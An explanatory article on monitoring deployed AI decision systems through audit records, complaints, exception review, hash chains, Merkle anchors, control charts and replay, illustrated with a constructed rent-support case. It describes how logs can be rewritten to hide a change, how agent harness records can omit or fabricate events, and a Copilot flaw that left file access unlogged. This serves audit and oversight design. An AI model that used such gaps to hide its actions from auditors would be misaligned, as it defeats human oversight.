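# Monitoring deployed AI decision systems through audit logs, complaints and exception review

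## What does monitoring a deployed decision system involve beyond measuring accuracy?

A decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about individual people or cases, together with the staff and rules around it. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, hospitals to pick out patients at risk of sepsis, and welfare agencies to grant or refuse benefits. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) cites a Pretrial Justice Institute figure that more than 60% of the US population lives in a jurisdiction that uses risk scores to help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Monitoring covers whatever an organisation does to find out whether the system's decisions are right once it is handling real cases.

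The provider is the organisation that builds or supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to decide cases. A bank that writes its own scoring software is both. Liu and colleagues point out that many public bodies lack the data and staff to build a system. These bodies buy one instead, and the vendor's performance figures then describe a different population from their own. Performance in the deployer's population can differ greatly from those figures. When outside researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system widely used in hospitals, it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

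The usual measure of quality is accuracy, the share of decisions that match the correct answer, but audit logs, complaints and exceptions provide further evidence once a system is running. An audit log is a time-ordered record of what the system received, produced and did, which the organisation keeps so that others can check it later. A complaint is a report by an affected person or a user that something went wrong, while an appeal is a formal request to have one decision reconsidered. An exception is a case separated from routine processing because it meets a stated condition, such as missing data, low model confidence or an override (a human decision that departs from the system's output). Reviewing logs, complaints and exceptions helps to distinguish an isolated mistake, such as one mistyped income, from a systemic error, which has a common cause and affects many cases.

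### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, an agency decides 10,000 applications for rent support a month and refuses 12% of them, or 1,200. Two per cent of the applicants, 200 people a month, are paid fortnightly, and the agency refuses 24 of them, also 12%. A software update then causes the system to treat fortnightly wages as weekly. This doubles these applicants' recorded wages, so some of them now appear to earn too much to qualify. Refusals among the 200 rise from 24 to 72 a month, so the agency wrongly refuses 48 people every month.

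The agency does not know the correct answer to all 10,000 applications, but if it did, it would find that the 48 wrong refusals lowered accuracy by 0.48 percentage points (48/10,000). A system that was 95% accurate before the update would be 94.52% accurate after it, and few managers would investigate a drop that small. Among the 200 people with fortnightly wages, the same 48 errors lower accuracy by 24 percentage points (48/200) and triple the refusal rate from 12% to 36%.

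So the error is almost invisible in the overall figures but glaring once somebody counts fortnightly earners separately. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that average performance in medicine can mask a decline in particular groups of patients. Breaking down the figures helps only if the groups chosen separate out the people the fault affects. An agency may well publish its refusals by age, sex and region, but pay frequency is a much less obvious choice, and nobody had a reason to make it before the update.

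### Correct answers that come late

The agency could detect even the 0.48-point change only if it had the correct answers, and after launch these come late or not at all. In card fraud, the bank learns that a payment was fraudulent when a customer reports it, days or weeks later. In clinical prediction, the wait can last months or years. Solozobov (2026) calls this interval the "blind period" in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. In regulated finance, where software changes also have to pass slow checks, six months or more can pass between first suspecting a problem and confirming it.

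*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how delayed outcomes affect an alarm. It simulates a mental-health classifier that handles 300 cases a day, with an alarm set to go off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, falls more than 5% below its starting level. When outcomes were available instantly, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental health, it never went off within the simulated period. A longer simulation might have given it time, but an alarm based on outcomes can't detect a decline until those outcomes arrive.

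Organisations therefore monitor indirect signals, above all the incoming data. If this month's applicants differ from last month's, the system may be working in conditions it was not built for. Solozobov tested a combination of such signals on a public fraud dataset of about 590,000 transactions, with changes introduced on purpose. The signals detected every change that altered the incoming data but missed those that altered only the data's relation to fraud. Better tuning would not have helped, because a method that looks only at inputs cannot detect a change that leaves them the same. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but this limitation follows from the definitions and does not depend on the dataset.

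The rent-support error falls between these cases. Applicants fill in the same forms as before, so a monitor on the forms would detect no change. A monitor placed after the misreading would receive up to 200 doubled wages among 10,000 applications. If that set off an alert, staff would still have to find the cause. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies and notes that statistical alerts of this kind often do not show whether a change comes from a parsing error inside the system or from something outside it, such as the season.

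### The refused applicant

Some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were correct. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in their 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*. The known outcomes, or "labels", exist only for part of the population, and the decisions being studied determine which part.

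D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem of missing outcome data as a graduate student, while advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know how machine learning might improve on its loan officers' decisions. When the officers had approved a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment record showed which decision was right. But loans the officers had refused had no repayment record, so the company could not check whether the software would have been right to approve them.

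Later work has narrowed the gap without closing it. D'Amour explains results by Ben-Michael and colleagues for a randomised trial in which some human decision makers get AI advice and others do not. The trial can establish exactly how the two groups differ in the quality of their decisions, even though nobody observes the outcomes of the people refused. Software deciding alone is harder to judge, since part of the comparison rests on people whom the humans turned away. With a single group of human decision makers and no further information, the uncertainty about the difference has the width

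(1 + ℓ) × Pr(the human refuses and the software would accept),

where ℓ is the cost of refusing a good borrower, measured against a cost of 1 for lending to a bad one. Take ten such applicants in every hundred, and let both kinds of error cost the same. If all ten would default, the software makes ten more errors per hundred on them than the officers did. If all ten would repay, it makes ten fewer. The data cannot decide between these extremes, and the range of twenty is what the formula gives. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise offers only partial answers where the decision maker saw information that the records lack. Exact ones need stronger assumptions, roughly that the records contain everything relevant to both the selection and the outcome, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of selection.

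It also matters whom the errors harm. D'Amour observes that in lending, the errors visible in the data mostly cost the lender money, while the hidden ones fall on the applicant. A lender could therefore study its losses carefully and learn very little about the people it should have accepted.

Refusals of rent support are easier to check than refusals of loans in one respect. A lender cannot observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, but a rent support agency can check a payslip to see whether an applicant earned too much. Someone has to reopen the file to do this. If the agency in the constructed example checks only the payments it makes, in order to catch overpayment, it will never find its 48 wrong refusals.

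### A correct model in a faulty process

The error in the example can occur even if the model is sound. The system converts wages into a weekly amount incorrectly, before it applies an income limit and a formula that may both be right. If the provider reran its accuracy test on correctly converted incomes, it could get the same good score as before. Processor load and memory use, the standard signs of a working service, would also look normal. Nirujan and colleagues point out that these measures can remain normal while a model's performance declines.

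Faults can also arise in what people do with a model's output. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study of a tool that suggested the most suitable employment programme for each jobseeker. Caseworkers largely ignored it, so more accurate suggestions would have made little difference. They also cite an observational study in which an early-warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin had weak or no effects on students' success. They conclude that an evaluation should follow the whole chain from prediction to decision to outcome. Monitoring should therefore cover the whole decision system, including its staff and rules, as well as the software's accuracy.

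### How NIST divides up the field

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that writes technical standards and guidance, published the most systematic recent attempt to map what monitoring involves beyond measuring accuracy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. (The attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216, but the same appendix gives a total of over 250.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way, arriving at six categories.

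| Category | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as it should |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure delivers a consistent service |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including transparency and the quality of outputs |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether the system keeps to laws, standards and guidelines |
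| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people |

This is a survey of expert opinion, with a particular focus on generative AI, and it did not test any monitoring method. Its main finding is that "best practices, validated methodologies, and common terminology" are still at an early stage. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

Other evidence supports this. Nirujan and colleagues found many designs and prototypes for monitoring and audit, but few long-term trials in real use and relatively little on human oversight. Their two screeners often disagreed at first about which studies to include, so the review's scope is somewhat uncertain. In medicine, Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The EU's AI Act already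 requires logging and human oversight for high-risk systems, so the law is somewhat ahead of the tested methods.

Logs, complaints and exception review do not each have their own category. Rao and colleagues discuss logging mainly under operational monitoring, where the concern is that records are scattered across many machines. Complaints fit best under human factors, alongside user feedback. Exception review falls under two categories. Participants asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, which belong to functionality, while how staff respond to the system's output belongs to human factors.

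In a decision system, the "user" is often the caseworker, and the refused applicant may never touch the software, so a programme that collects user feedback could run for years without hearing from anyone the system had harmed. Dividing monitoring between teams can also hide errors. If engineers keep the logs, a service desk answers the complaints and senior caseworkers review the exceptions, each team may see part of the fortnightly-wage error and none may recognise it.

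Each kind of evidence covers something that the others miss. The audit log includes every applicant, even those who never complained and whose files nobody reopened, so the agency can use it to count everyone affected. A complaint can provide facts that never entered the system and reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) calls these problems "unknown unknowns". One bad experience does not prove a fault in the system, however. In exception review, a trained person judges the whole file and can catch a wrong decision that looks ordinary in the log and that the applicant has accepted as correct.

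## What must an audit log record, and how can it be trusted?

The rent-support agency has to search its audit log to find the people harmed by its software update. Most software writes logs, but mainly to help programmers trace faults. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes these logs from audit records. An ordinary log entry is often free text, and a program writes one only where a programmer chose to include it, so the log may be incomplete. An audit record has agreed fields. The paper's proposed design creates one record per decision, and every component that handles the decision adds to it, so staff don't have to match up separate logs afterwards.

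### The contents of a decision record

A decision record is the set of audit log entries for one decision. The table shows the record for one applicant in the constructed example. She earns 800 a fortnight, or 400 a week, which is below the weekly income limit of 500. After the update, the system treats her as earning 800 a week and so refuses her.

| Field | Entry | Question that nobody can answer without it |
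|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Application 4412 | Which letter, payment, complaint or appeal belongs to this decision? |
| Time | 3 June, 10:14 | Did the decision come before or after the update? |
| Inputs as received | Wage 800, paid fortnightly | What did the applicant tell the agency? |
| Derived values | Weekly income 800 | What did the system calculate from her answers? |
| Model, rule and threshold versions | Income conversion 7.2; limit of 500, version 3 | Which other decisions did the same version make? |
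| Output and confidence | Refuse; no confidence score, since a fixed rule applied | What did the system recommend, and how certain was it? |
| Reason given | Income over the limit | What would the applicant have to disprove on appeal? |
| Person involved | Caseworker 14, authorised to approve | Did anyone with the power to change the result see the case? |
| Override and its reason | None | Did staff depart from the system's output, and why? |
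| Final action | Application refused | What happened to her, whatever the software recommended? |
| Notice sent | Refusal letter, 4 June | Did the agency tell her in time for an appeal? |

The system treated the applicant's wage of 800 a fortnight as 800 a week, and a reviewer can identify that error only if the log records the wage, the pay frequency and the weekly income the system calculated. If the log records only the weekly income of 800, the applicant looks like anyone else who earns too much. Adding the wage does not help, because the record of someone paid 800 a week would show the same two figures. With the pay frequency and the weekly income but not the wage, the reviewer cannot recalculate the income. With the wage and the frequency but not the weekly income, she can work out that the applicant earns 400 a week, which is below the limit, and that the refusal looks wrong. However,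 she cannot tell whether the system misconverted the wage, applied an old limit or added income from another source.

The version numbers connect this error to the update. Staff also need to know which versions were in use before they can replay logged inputs through an earlier one. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a tool that checks AI systems' documentation against the EU's AI Act, marks a log as deficient if it lacks a link to the system version needed to reproduce the result.

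A deployer that buys its model may not know which version it is running. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that a provider can update a model without notice, after which an investigator may be unable to reproduce an earlier result. Some evidence also exists only briefly, such as the full text that a system assembles for a language model, which few systems store. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, found a related problem while working with a bank's software and compliance teams. A company that builds recruitment software on another firm's model needs technical information that only that firm has, and whatever the company cannot obtain is also missing for the employer using the software.

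*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) considers whether a log can settle questions of fact, such as whether a human was able to intervene. To settle that question, the log must show that someone had the authority to stop the system's action and enough time to do so. A record of what the system did and when is not enough, even with a name in the "person involved" field. More generally, Janssen argues that a record must identify the category of each event and the relation between events on which the answer depends. The paper includes a plan to test this on panels of experts, but no results yet.

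### A published schema

Solozobov, whose work on delayed outcomes appeared in the previous section, has also published a template for decision records. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, calls it the Decision Event Schema. Its fields fall into six groups:

- context, meaning the inputs with their sources and versions
- logic, meaning the rules or model applied and the output
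- boundary, meaning the other systems that contributed to the decision or will use it
- quality, meaning confidence and the condition of the data
- human override
- time, including the fields that protect the record against tampering

If a person changes the system's output, the schema requires the record to contain the original output, the new one, the time, the person's role and identifier, and a reason. This prevents anonymous overrides, but a caseworker can still type "reviewed" as the reason every time, and Solozobov concedes that the practice of filling in such fields can deteriorate, as with any other documentation.

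Only ten fields are compulsory. They include the decision's identifier, type, output and time, and whether an override occurred, but not the inputs. A record of the fortnightly-paid applicant could therefore satisfy the schema without including her wages. The short form exists for systems that make thousands of decisions a second, such as card-fraud checks. Solozobov estimates 200 to 500 bytes for a short record and 5 to 20 kilobytes for a full one. The rent-support agency does not need the short form, because 10,000 full records a month would take up at most 200 megabytes. It would also have to add a field for the refusal letter, because the schema has none.

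*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) rates how many of the schema's six groups four types of system can fill from what they already produce, without extra logging. Fixed rules completely fill five groups, a model combined with rules three, a model with human review one, and a team of AI agents none. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and the results depend heavily on the scoring. If partly filled groups count as half, the model with human review rises from one group to the equivalent of 3.5. The schema defines its "boundary" group as links between systems, but the ratings for that group mostly concern whether anyone can read the decision thresholds. Without it, the four types fill four, two, one and none of the remaining five groups, so their order stays the same.

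Solozobov notes that even a full record shows only the data the system received, which may differ from what was true. In the rent-support case, the system received the correct wage and frequency and the error came afterwards, so the record can expose it. If an employer's payroll feed had wrongly labelled the wage "weekly" before sending it, all the fields would agree and the refusal would look correct.

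### Decisions shared among several AI agents

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that works towards a goal in several steps and can use other programs. In a multi-agent system, one agent splits a task and passes the parts to others. Suppose the rent-support agency replaced its software with such a system, in which one agent reads payslips, a second calculates income, a third applies the rules and a fourth writes the letter.

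The schema assumes a single moment at which inputs go in and a decision comes out. Here a chain of smaller decisions produces the final one, which Solozobov calls "decision diffusion". The evidence is also scattered, because each agent keeps its own log in its own format, often without a shared case number, and may discard its working text when it finishes. The payslip agent's log might contain "800, fortnightly" and the income agent's log only "800 a week". Nobody would notice the contradiction without a way to match the two entries. Responsibility becomes unclear too, because the coordinating agent has access to little of the others' work and the others don't have access to the whole case.

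Solozobov proposes that every agent record the task it received, the rules it checked, the work it passed on and its result, with identifiers linking each task to the one it came from. The records would also state what each agent had authority to do, and a separate mechanism would combine them and check for gaps. Solozobov expects that this would still leave four of the six field groups only partly filled and the other two impossible to fill. If an agent belongs to an outside vendor, the deployer cannot force it to produce these records. A language model's account of its reasons may also be a plausible explanation composed afterwards. Nobody has yet built the full proposal. Solozobov has begun a pilot on vendors' toolkits, described in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), which notes that the preprints defining the schema have not been peer reviewed.

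### Hashes and chains of hashes

Suppose a manager tries to hide the fault by changing the applicant's logged wage from 800 to 1,600 a fortnight. Her weekly income would then appear to be 800, and the refusal would look right. Tamper evidence lets an inspector detect such a change but does not prevent it.

The basic tool is a hash, a number of fixed length that a formula produces from any piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, and changed data almost certainly give a different one. In a hash chain, the formula for each entry also uses the previous entry's hash. A toy formula multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the logged wage, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder.

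| Entry | Wage | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 7 × 0 + 310 = 310 | 19 |
| 2 | 800 | 7 × 19 + 800 = 933 | 60 |
| 3 | 450 | 7 × 60 + 450 = 870 | 94 |

If the manager changes the second wage to 1,600, an inspector who repeats the calculation gets 84, while the log still contains 60. The manager could replace the 60 with 84, but then the third entry's hash should be 68, and the log contains 94. To hide one change, the manager has to recalculate the hash of that entry and every entry after it.

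The toy formula is too weak for real use, since a wage of 1,576 also produces 60 and would pass unnoticed. Real logs use formulas such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

Even an honest correction must leave the old entry in place. In the Decision Event Schema, later information goes into a new record that refers to the original decision. If a refused applicant wins an appeal, the log contains both the refusal and its reversal.

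### Merkle trees and outside anchors

Checking a single entry in a hash chain can mean recalculating a long stretch of the log. A Merkle tree reduces this work. For four records, A, B, C and D, the system hashes each one, then hashes the hashes of A and B together, and does the same for C and D. It then hashes these two results into one number, the root, which changes if any record changes.

To prove that record C is in the log, the agency supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. An inspector who already has the root computes the hash of C, combines it with the hash of D, combines the result with the hash for A and B, and checks whether the final hash matches the root. The inspector does not need to see the other three records, so an applicant could check that her own case was in the log without learning anything about other people's.

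The proof grows slowly as the log grows. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a log of this kind for AI agents and measured a proof of 448 bytes for 10,000 entries, the number of decisions the rent-support agency makes in a month. The proof is this small because 14 rounds of pairing cover up to 16,384 entries (2¹⁴), and each round adds only one 32-byte hash. A Merkle tree also allows a "consistency proof", which shows that last month's log is the unaltered beginning of this month's.

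Someone who controls the whole system can still rebuild a chain or a tree. In the toy example, the manager could change the wage and replace the hashes with 84 and 68, and the chain would pass every check. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026) reports this weakness in its prototype, which filters what an AI assistant can see on a shared screen. The prototype's check accepts even an empty log.

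The remedy is for the agency to lodge an anchor with another organisation at regular intervals. The anchor consists of the latest hash, or the root of the tree, and the number of entries. If a regulator has noted "three entries, last hash 94", neither the rewritten chain ending in 68 nor a shortened one ending in 60 will match. An anchor cannot reveal changes made before it was lodged, so shorter intervals leave less time for undetected changes. Zhang leaves outside anchoring to future work and accepts that, without it, the design does not protect against an operator with full access to the machine.

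### What an intact log does not prove

Tamper evidence shows that nobody has altered an entry since a certain time, but the entry may have been false when the system wrote it. After the faulty update, the rent-support system would log a weekly income of 800 and seal it with a valid hash. False records can do great damage when people trust the system that produced them, as happened with the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which recorded shortfalls that did not exist.

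An intact log may still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no test that looks only at the log can reliably certify that every event followed the rules, however strong the cryptography. The proof compares two months in which a system's log contains exactly the same entries. In the first month, the log is complete. In the second, there was also a violation that the system never logged. Every hash and signature is identical, so the test must give both months the same verdict. If it certifies that every event followed the rules, it is wrong about the second month.

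Some experimental evidence supports the argument. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running AI agents and found that in all of them, only the program driving the agent wrote the agent's record. When AI models from three vendors and a panel of people read such records, some altered by the researchers, the best reader noticed only half of the alterations. A separate ledger of the messages between the program and the model made it possible to see what the record had omitted or added. Zhao reports that in the same work, a hash chain flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the program flagged all 28.

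In August 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its widely used AI assistant for office work, after a security researcher reported that it could open and summarise files without leaving the expected entries in the audit log. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft rated the flaw as important but reportedly chose not to notify its customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another specialist had pointed out errors in the logging at a conference a year earlier, so customers' logs may have been wrong for months. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) mentions no specific harm. This is only partly reassuring, because customers would look for improper access in the same log that was missing entries.

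### Checking for missing entries

Entries can also disappear by accident when several programs write to the same log at once. In a test reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), 9.66% of records were lost without warning when two programs were writing, and 31.32% when eight were.

Numbering the entries exposes some losses. If the log goes from 4411 to 4413, someone should look for 4412. But if the system assigns a number only when it writes an entry, decisions that never reach the log leave no gap. The agency should therefore number each application on arrival, before any software decides it, and later check that every number has a decision record.

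The stronger check is to compare the log with a record that somebody else keeps. For the rent-support agency, that could be the printing company's list of refusal letters and the bank's list of payments. After the update, the agency refuses 1,248 of the month's 10,000 applicants (the usual 1,200 plus the 48 wrong refusals). If the printer sent 1,248 refusal letters but the log contains 1,241 refusals, at least seven decisions are missing from the log. Staff should match individual case numbers, because one missing entry and one false entry would cancel out in the totals. They should check each letter against the log to find refusals that nobody logged, and each logged refusal against the letters to find applicants who were not told.

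The second list has to be independent of the audit log. If the printer receives its instructions from the log, a decision missing from the log will produce no letter, and the two lists will agree. Even with independent lists, a mismatch doesn't show what caused it. Zhao gives a constructed case in which an agent's signed log contains three emails and the mail server's log contains four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the agent's log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao recommends calling such a case undecidable and naming the record that would have settled it.

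None of these checks would catch the 48 wrong refusals. Each of those applicants has a decision record and a letter, so the lists match.

### When a record counts as saved

When a program writes an entry to a log, the entry often goes only into the computer's memory at first, and the operating system copies it to disk a little later. If the power fails before then, the entry is lost, even though the applicant may already have received a decision. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured the overhead of preventing this loss. The paper's prototype returns a signed receipt for every decision it logs, showing whether the record had been saved durably when the receipt was issued.

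| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only, no log entry | 0.9 microseconds | about 1,718,000 |
| Log entry not yet forced to disk | 141.9 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Log entry forced to disk before the reply | about 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

Waiting for each entry to be written to disk therefore made requests more than a hundred times slower than leaving the entry in memory. Running more requests in parallel did not help, because entries had to queue for the next number in a single sequence. Saving an entry took about 4 milliseconds with one worker and 32 with eight. If a write fails, the prototype stops instead of continuing with a gap in the log, and after a restart it rejects a log whose numbers are not continuous.

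The tests ran on one Apple computer with a very simple decision rule, so the figures will differ on other hardware. The released code for Beshane's earlier version of the system did not reproduce its claimed performance, and the new version makes narrower claims. For example, it does not prove that the model ran as stated, or protect against someone who restores an older but valid copy of the entire log.

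The delay matters more as the number of decisions grows. With this design, a card network handling thousands of payments a second could not wait for each record to be written to disk. At 242 records a second, the rent-support agency could save a month's 10,000 decisions in about 41 seconds, so it has no good reason to risk losing any.

### Retention and data protection

An agency that deletes its records early may be unable to find the people it has harmed. Suppose the rent-support fault is discovered nine months after the update, when the agency has wrongly refused 432 people (48 a month). If it keeps records for six months, the minimum in the EU's AI Act, it can identify 288 of them, but the other 144 are no longer in the log. Keeping records longer, however, means holding the wages, household details and refusals of thousands of people unaffected by the fault, and data protection law requires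 organisations to limit the data they hold and, in some circumstances, to erase it.

Tamper-evident logs make it harder to delete personal data, because erasing one person's entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. A common solution is to store personal details separately and put only their hash in the log. The agency can then delete the details, or destroy the key to an encrypted copy, without breaking the chain. Solozobov hashes inputs that identify people by default and replaces staff names with pseudonyms.

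For the rent-support agency, that default would bring back the original problem. A reviewer can use a hash to confirm a wage that somebody shows her, but once the readable wage is gone, she can't halve the hash to recalculate the weekly income. A plain hash also doesn't keep a wage secret. Beshane warns that hashing does not protect values with few possibilities, and a computer can quickly hash every plausible wage until one matches. Combining each wage with a secret random number before hashing makes such guessing impractical, if the agency stores the number elsewhere and deletes it along with the wage.

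The agency therefore needs readable wages and pay frequencies for as long as it might have to reopen decisions, with strict limits on who may see them. The independent lists can hold much less. Zhao recommends that a second record contain only the fields needed for the comparison, which for refusal letters might be a case number and a date. The agency can keep monthly totals after deleting the personal data. If it first compiled a table of refusals by pay frequency, the table would still show the rise from 24 to 72 without identifying the 72 people.

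## How do logs show errors that nobody has reported?

Refusals at the rent-support agency vary from month to month, so someone has to decide whether a rise like the one from 24 to 72 among applicants paid fortnightly is too large to be due to chance.

### Control charts

A control chart plots a figure over time against limits that it should rarely cross by chance. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, describe two curves, a "chart statistic" and a "control limit", with an alarm when the first exceeds the second. For the agency, the chart statistic would be the monthly refusal rate. If the usual rate is p and n people apply, chance typically moves the rate by one standard deviation:

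σ = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The conventional limits lie three standard deviations on either side of the usual rate, which is 12% in the constructed example.

| | All applicants | Paid fortnightly |
|---|---|---|
| Applications in the month (n) | 10,000 | 200 |
| σ, in percentage points | √(0.12 × 0.88/10,000) = 0.325 | √(0.12 × 0.88/200) = 2.30 |
| Limits (12% ± 3σ) | 11.0% to 13.0% | 5.1% to 18.9% |
| Refusal rate after the update | 12.48% | 36% |
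| Distance from the usual rate | 1.5σ | 10.4σ |

The overall rate stays well inside its limits, while the rate for the 200 is almost double its upper limit. The formula assumes that applications are independent. If a factory closes and hundreds of similar people apply at once, the rate will vary more than the formula predicts, so the agency should also check the limits against the variation in past months.

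This chart treats each month separately. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over time, so it can detect a small change that persists. The update adds 48 refusals a month, and the monthly total has a standard deviation of about 32.5 from chance alone. After five months the excess is 240, which is more than three times the standard deviation of the five-month total, about 73 (32.5 × √5). Since nobody knows when the change began, a CUSUM takes the largest sum over all possible starting points and needs a somewhat higher limit to compensate. The agency could detect the error this way without separating out pay frequency, but only after wrongly refusing at least 240 people.

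### False alarms from many charts

The agency could chart every answer on the application form in case one of them, such as pay frequency, matters, but each extra chart adds false alarms that the agency must investigate. A figure that varies only by chance falls outside three-sigma limits about 0.27% of the time. With 100 independent groups, roughly one month in four will have at least one false alarm.

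Feng and colleagues note that a monitor has to correct for repeated testing, both across groups and over time. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a given month at 5%, the agency could set the chance for each of its 100 charts at 0.05%. This widens the limits to about 3.5σ and raises the upper limit for the 200 applicants from 18.9% to 20.0%. The chart would still easily detect a refusal rate of 36%. But it would no longer detect a fault that wrongly refused 15 of these applicants a month, because the resulting rate of 19.5% is above the old limit but below the new one.

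Small groups are also harder to monitor. If the agency splits the 200 applicants among ten regions, each chart covers 20 people and its upper limit rises to 33.8%, or 6.8 refusals. After the update, each region would average 7.2 refusals, so in many months some regions would stay below the limit despite the error.

### Replay

A control chart works on groups that someone has chosen beforehand. In a replay, the agency runs the month's 10,000 logged inputs through the old version of the system, compares the results with the logged decisions to find the affected cases, and only then looks for what those cases have in common.

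| | Old version approves | Old version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Updated version approves | 8,752 | 0 |
| Updated version refuses | 48 | 1,200 |

The 48 changed outcomes all belong to applicants paid fortnightly. If the update had affected people at random, only about one of the 48 would have been in that group, so the cause is probably how the update handles fortnightly pay. Replay can also reveal changes that cancel out in the totals. If the update had also wrongly approved 48 other people, the refusal rate would have stayed at 12%, but 96 outcomes would have differed.

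The replay has to start from the wage and pay frequency the applicant entered. If it starts from the logged weekly income of 800, the old version will refuse her too, which will hide the error. The agency also needs the old model, the old thresholds and the old code that prepared the inputs. Solozobov names conditions that make such reconstruction unreliable, including online learning, in which a model keeps adjusting itself, so there may be no fixed old version to run. Reconstruction is also unreliable if the data store cannot return the values it held on the day of the decision.

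Outside data cause the same difficulty. Suppose the system looks up each applicant's savings at a bank. The balance may have changed by the time of the replay, so a different outcome could come from the balance or from the software. The agency can avoid this by logging the bank's original reply. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, researchers recalculated child-welfare risk scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen.

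Some systems also give different answers to the same input, which Rao and colleagues describe as typical of AI systems. The agency should first replay the inputs through the current version to measure how often outcomes change by chance. If 1% do, a replay through the old version would produce about 98 changes among the 9,800 other applicants and about 50 among the 200, instead of the two expected by chance. The error would still be detectable, but nobody could tell from one run which of the 50 people it had affected.

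A replay shows that two versions disagree, but someone still has to find out which is right. Solozobov warns that a log can contain enough to repeat a decision but too little to judge whether it was appropriate. In his example, a card payment scores 0.72 for fraud risk, below the review threshold of 0.75, and later proves fraudulent. A replay would again give 0.72 and let the payment through. The score may have been too low or the threshold too high for that type of payment. For the 48 refusals, a few payslips would show which version was right.

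The agency can also recalculate a single value without an old version. If it halves each wage marked "fortnightly" and compares the result with the logged weekly income, the two figures will differ in all 200 records. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, constructed a similar case in which a system flagged a change to a clinical trial under a rule that covered only changes made after the trial had started. The record was complete and truthful, and it passed all four of the paper's automated checks, but anyone who compared the dates with the rule could see the mistake. A program could also have caught it if someone had written a check for that rule.

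### Reconciliation with independent records

Matching the log against the printer's letters and the bank's payments finds only missing decisions. To detect the 48 wrong refusals, the agency has to compare the incomes in its log with another source, such as the monthly earnings a tax office might hold from employers. The tax office would have about 1,733 a month for the applicant who earns 400 a week, while the agency's logged income of 800 a week comes to about 3,467 a month. One such mismatch could be a typing error or a lost job, but when 200 logged incomes are all twice the tax office's figure, the cause is almost certainly in the agency's software.

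Reconciliation can also expose a false record. Brandes altered a truthful record of a disputed decision by changing a dissenting vote to agreement, which made the result unanimous. The false version passed all four checks, and nothing in it looked wrong to a reader. The only way to discover the change was to compare the record with a log that the decision maker had not written.

### Testing a gap between groups as cases arrive

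With monthly charts, the agency discovers problems only at the end of the month. It could compare the refusal rates of two groups more often, but each repeat of a standard statistical test adds another chance of a false alarm. Even a monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this problem with an imaginary gambler who suspects that the system treats two groups differently. She starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on pairs of applicants, one from each group. After each pair, she multiplies her wealth by

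1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁),

where Y₀ and Y₁ are each 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The stake, λ, lies between −1 and 1, and she has to choose it before she sees the pair. Suppose Y₀ is the applicant paid fortnightly and λ is 0.5. If the system refuses only that applicant, her wealth grows by half. If it refuses only the other one, her wealth halves, and if both get the same answer it does not change.

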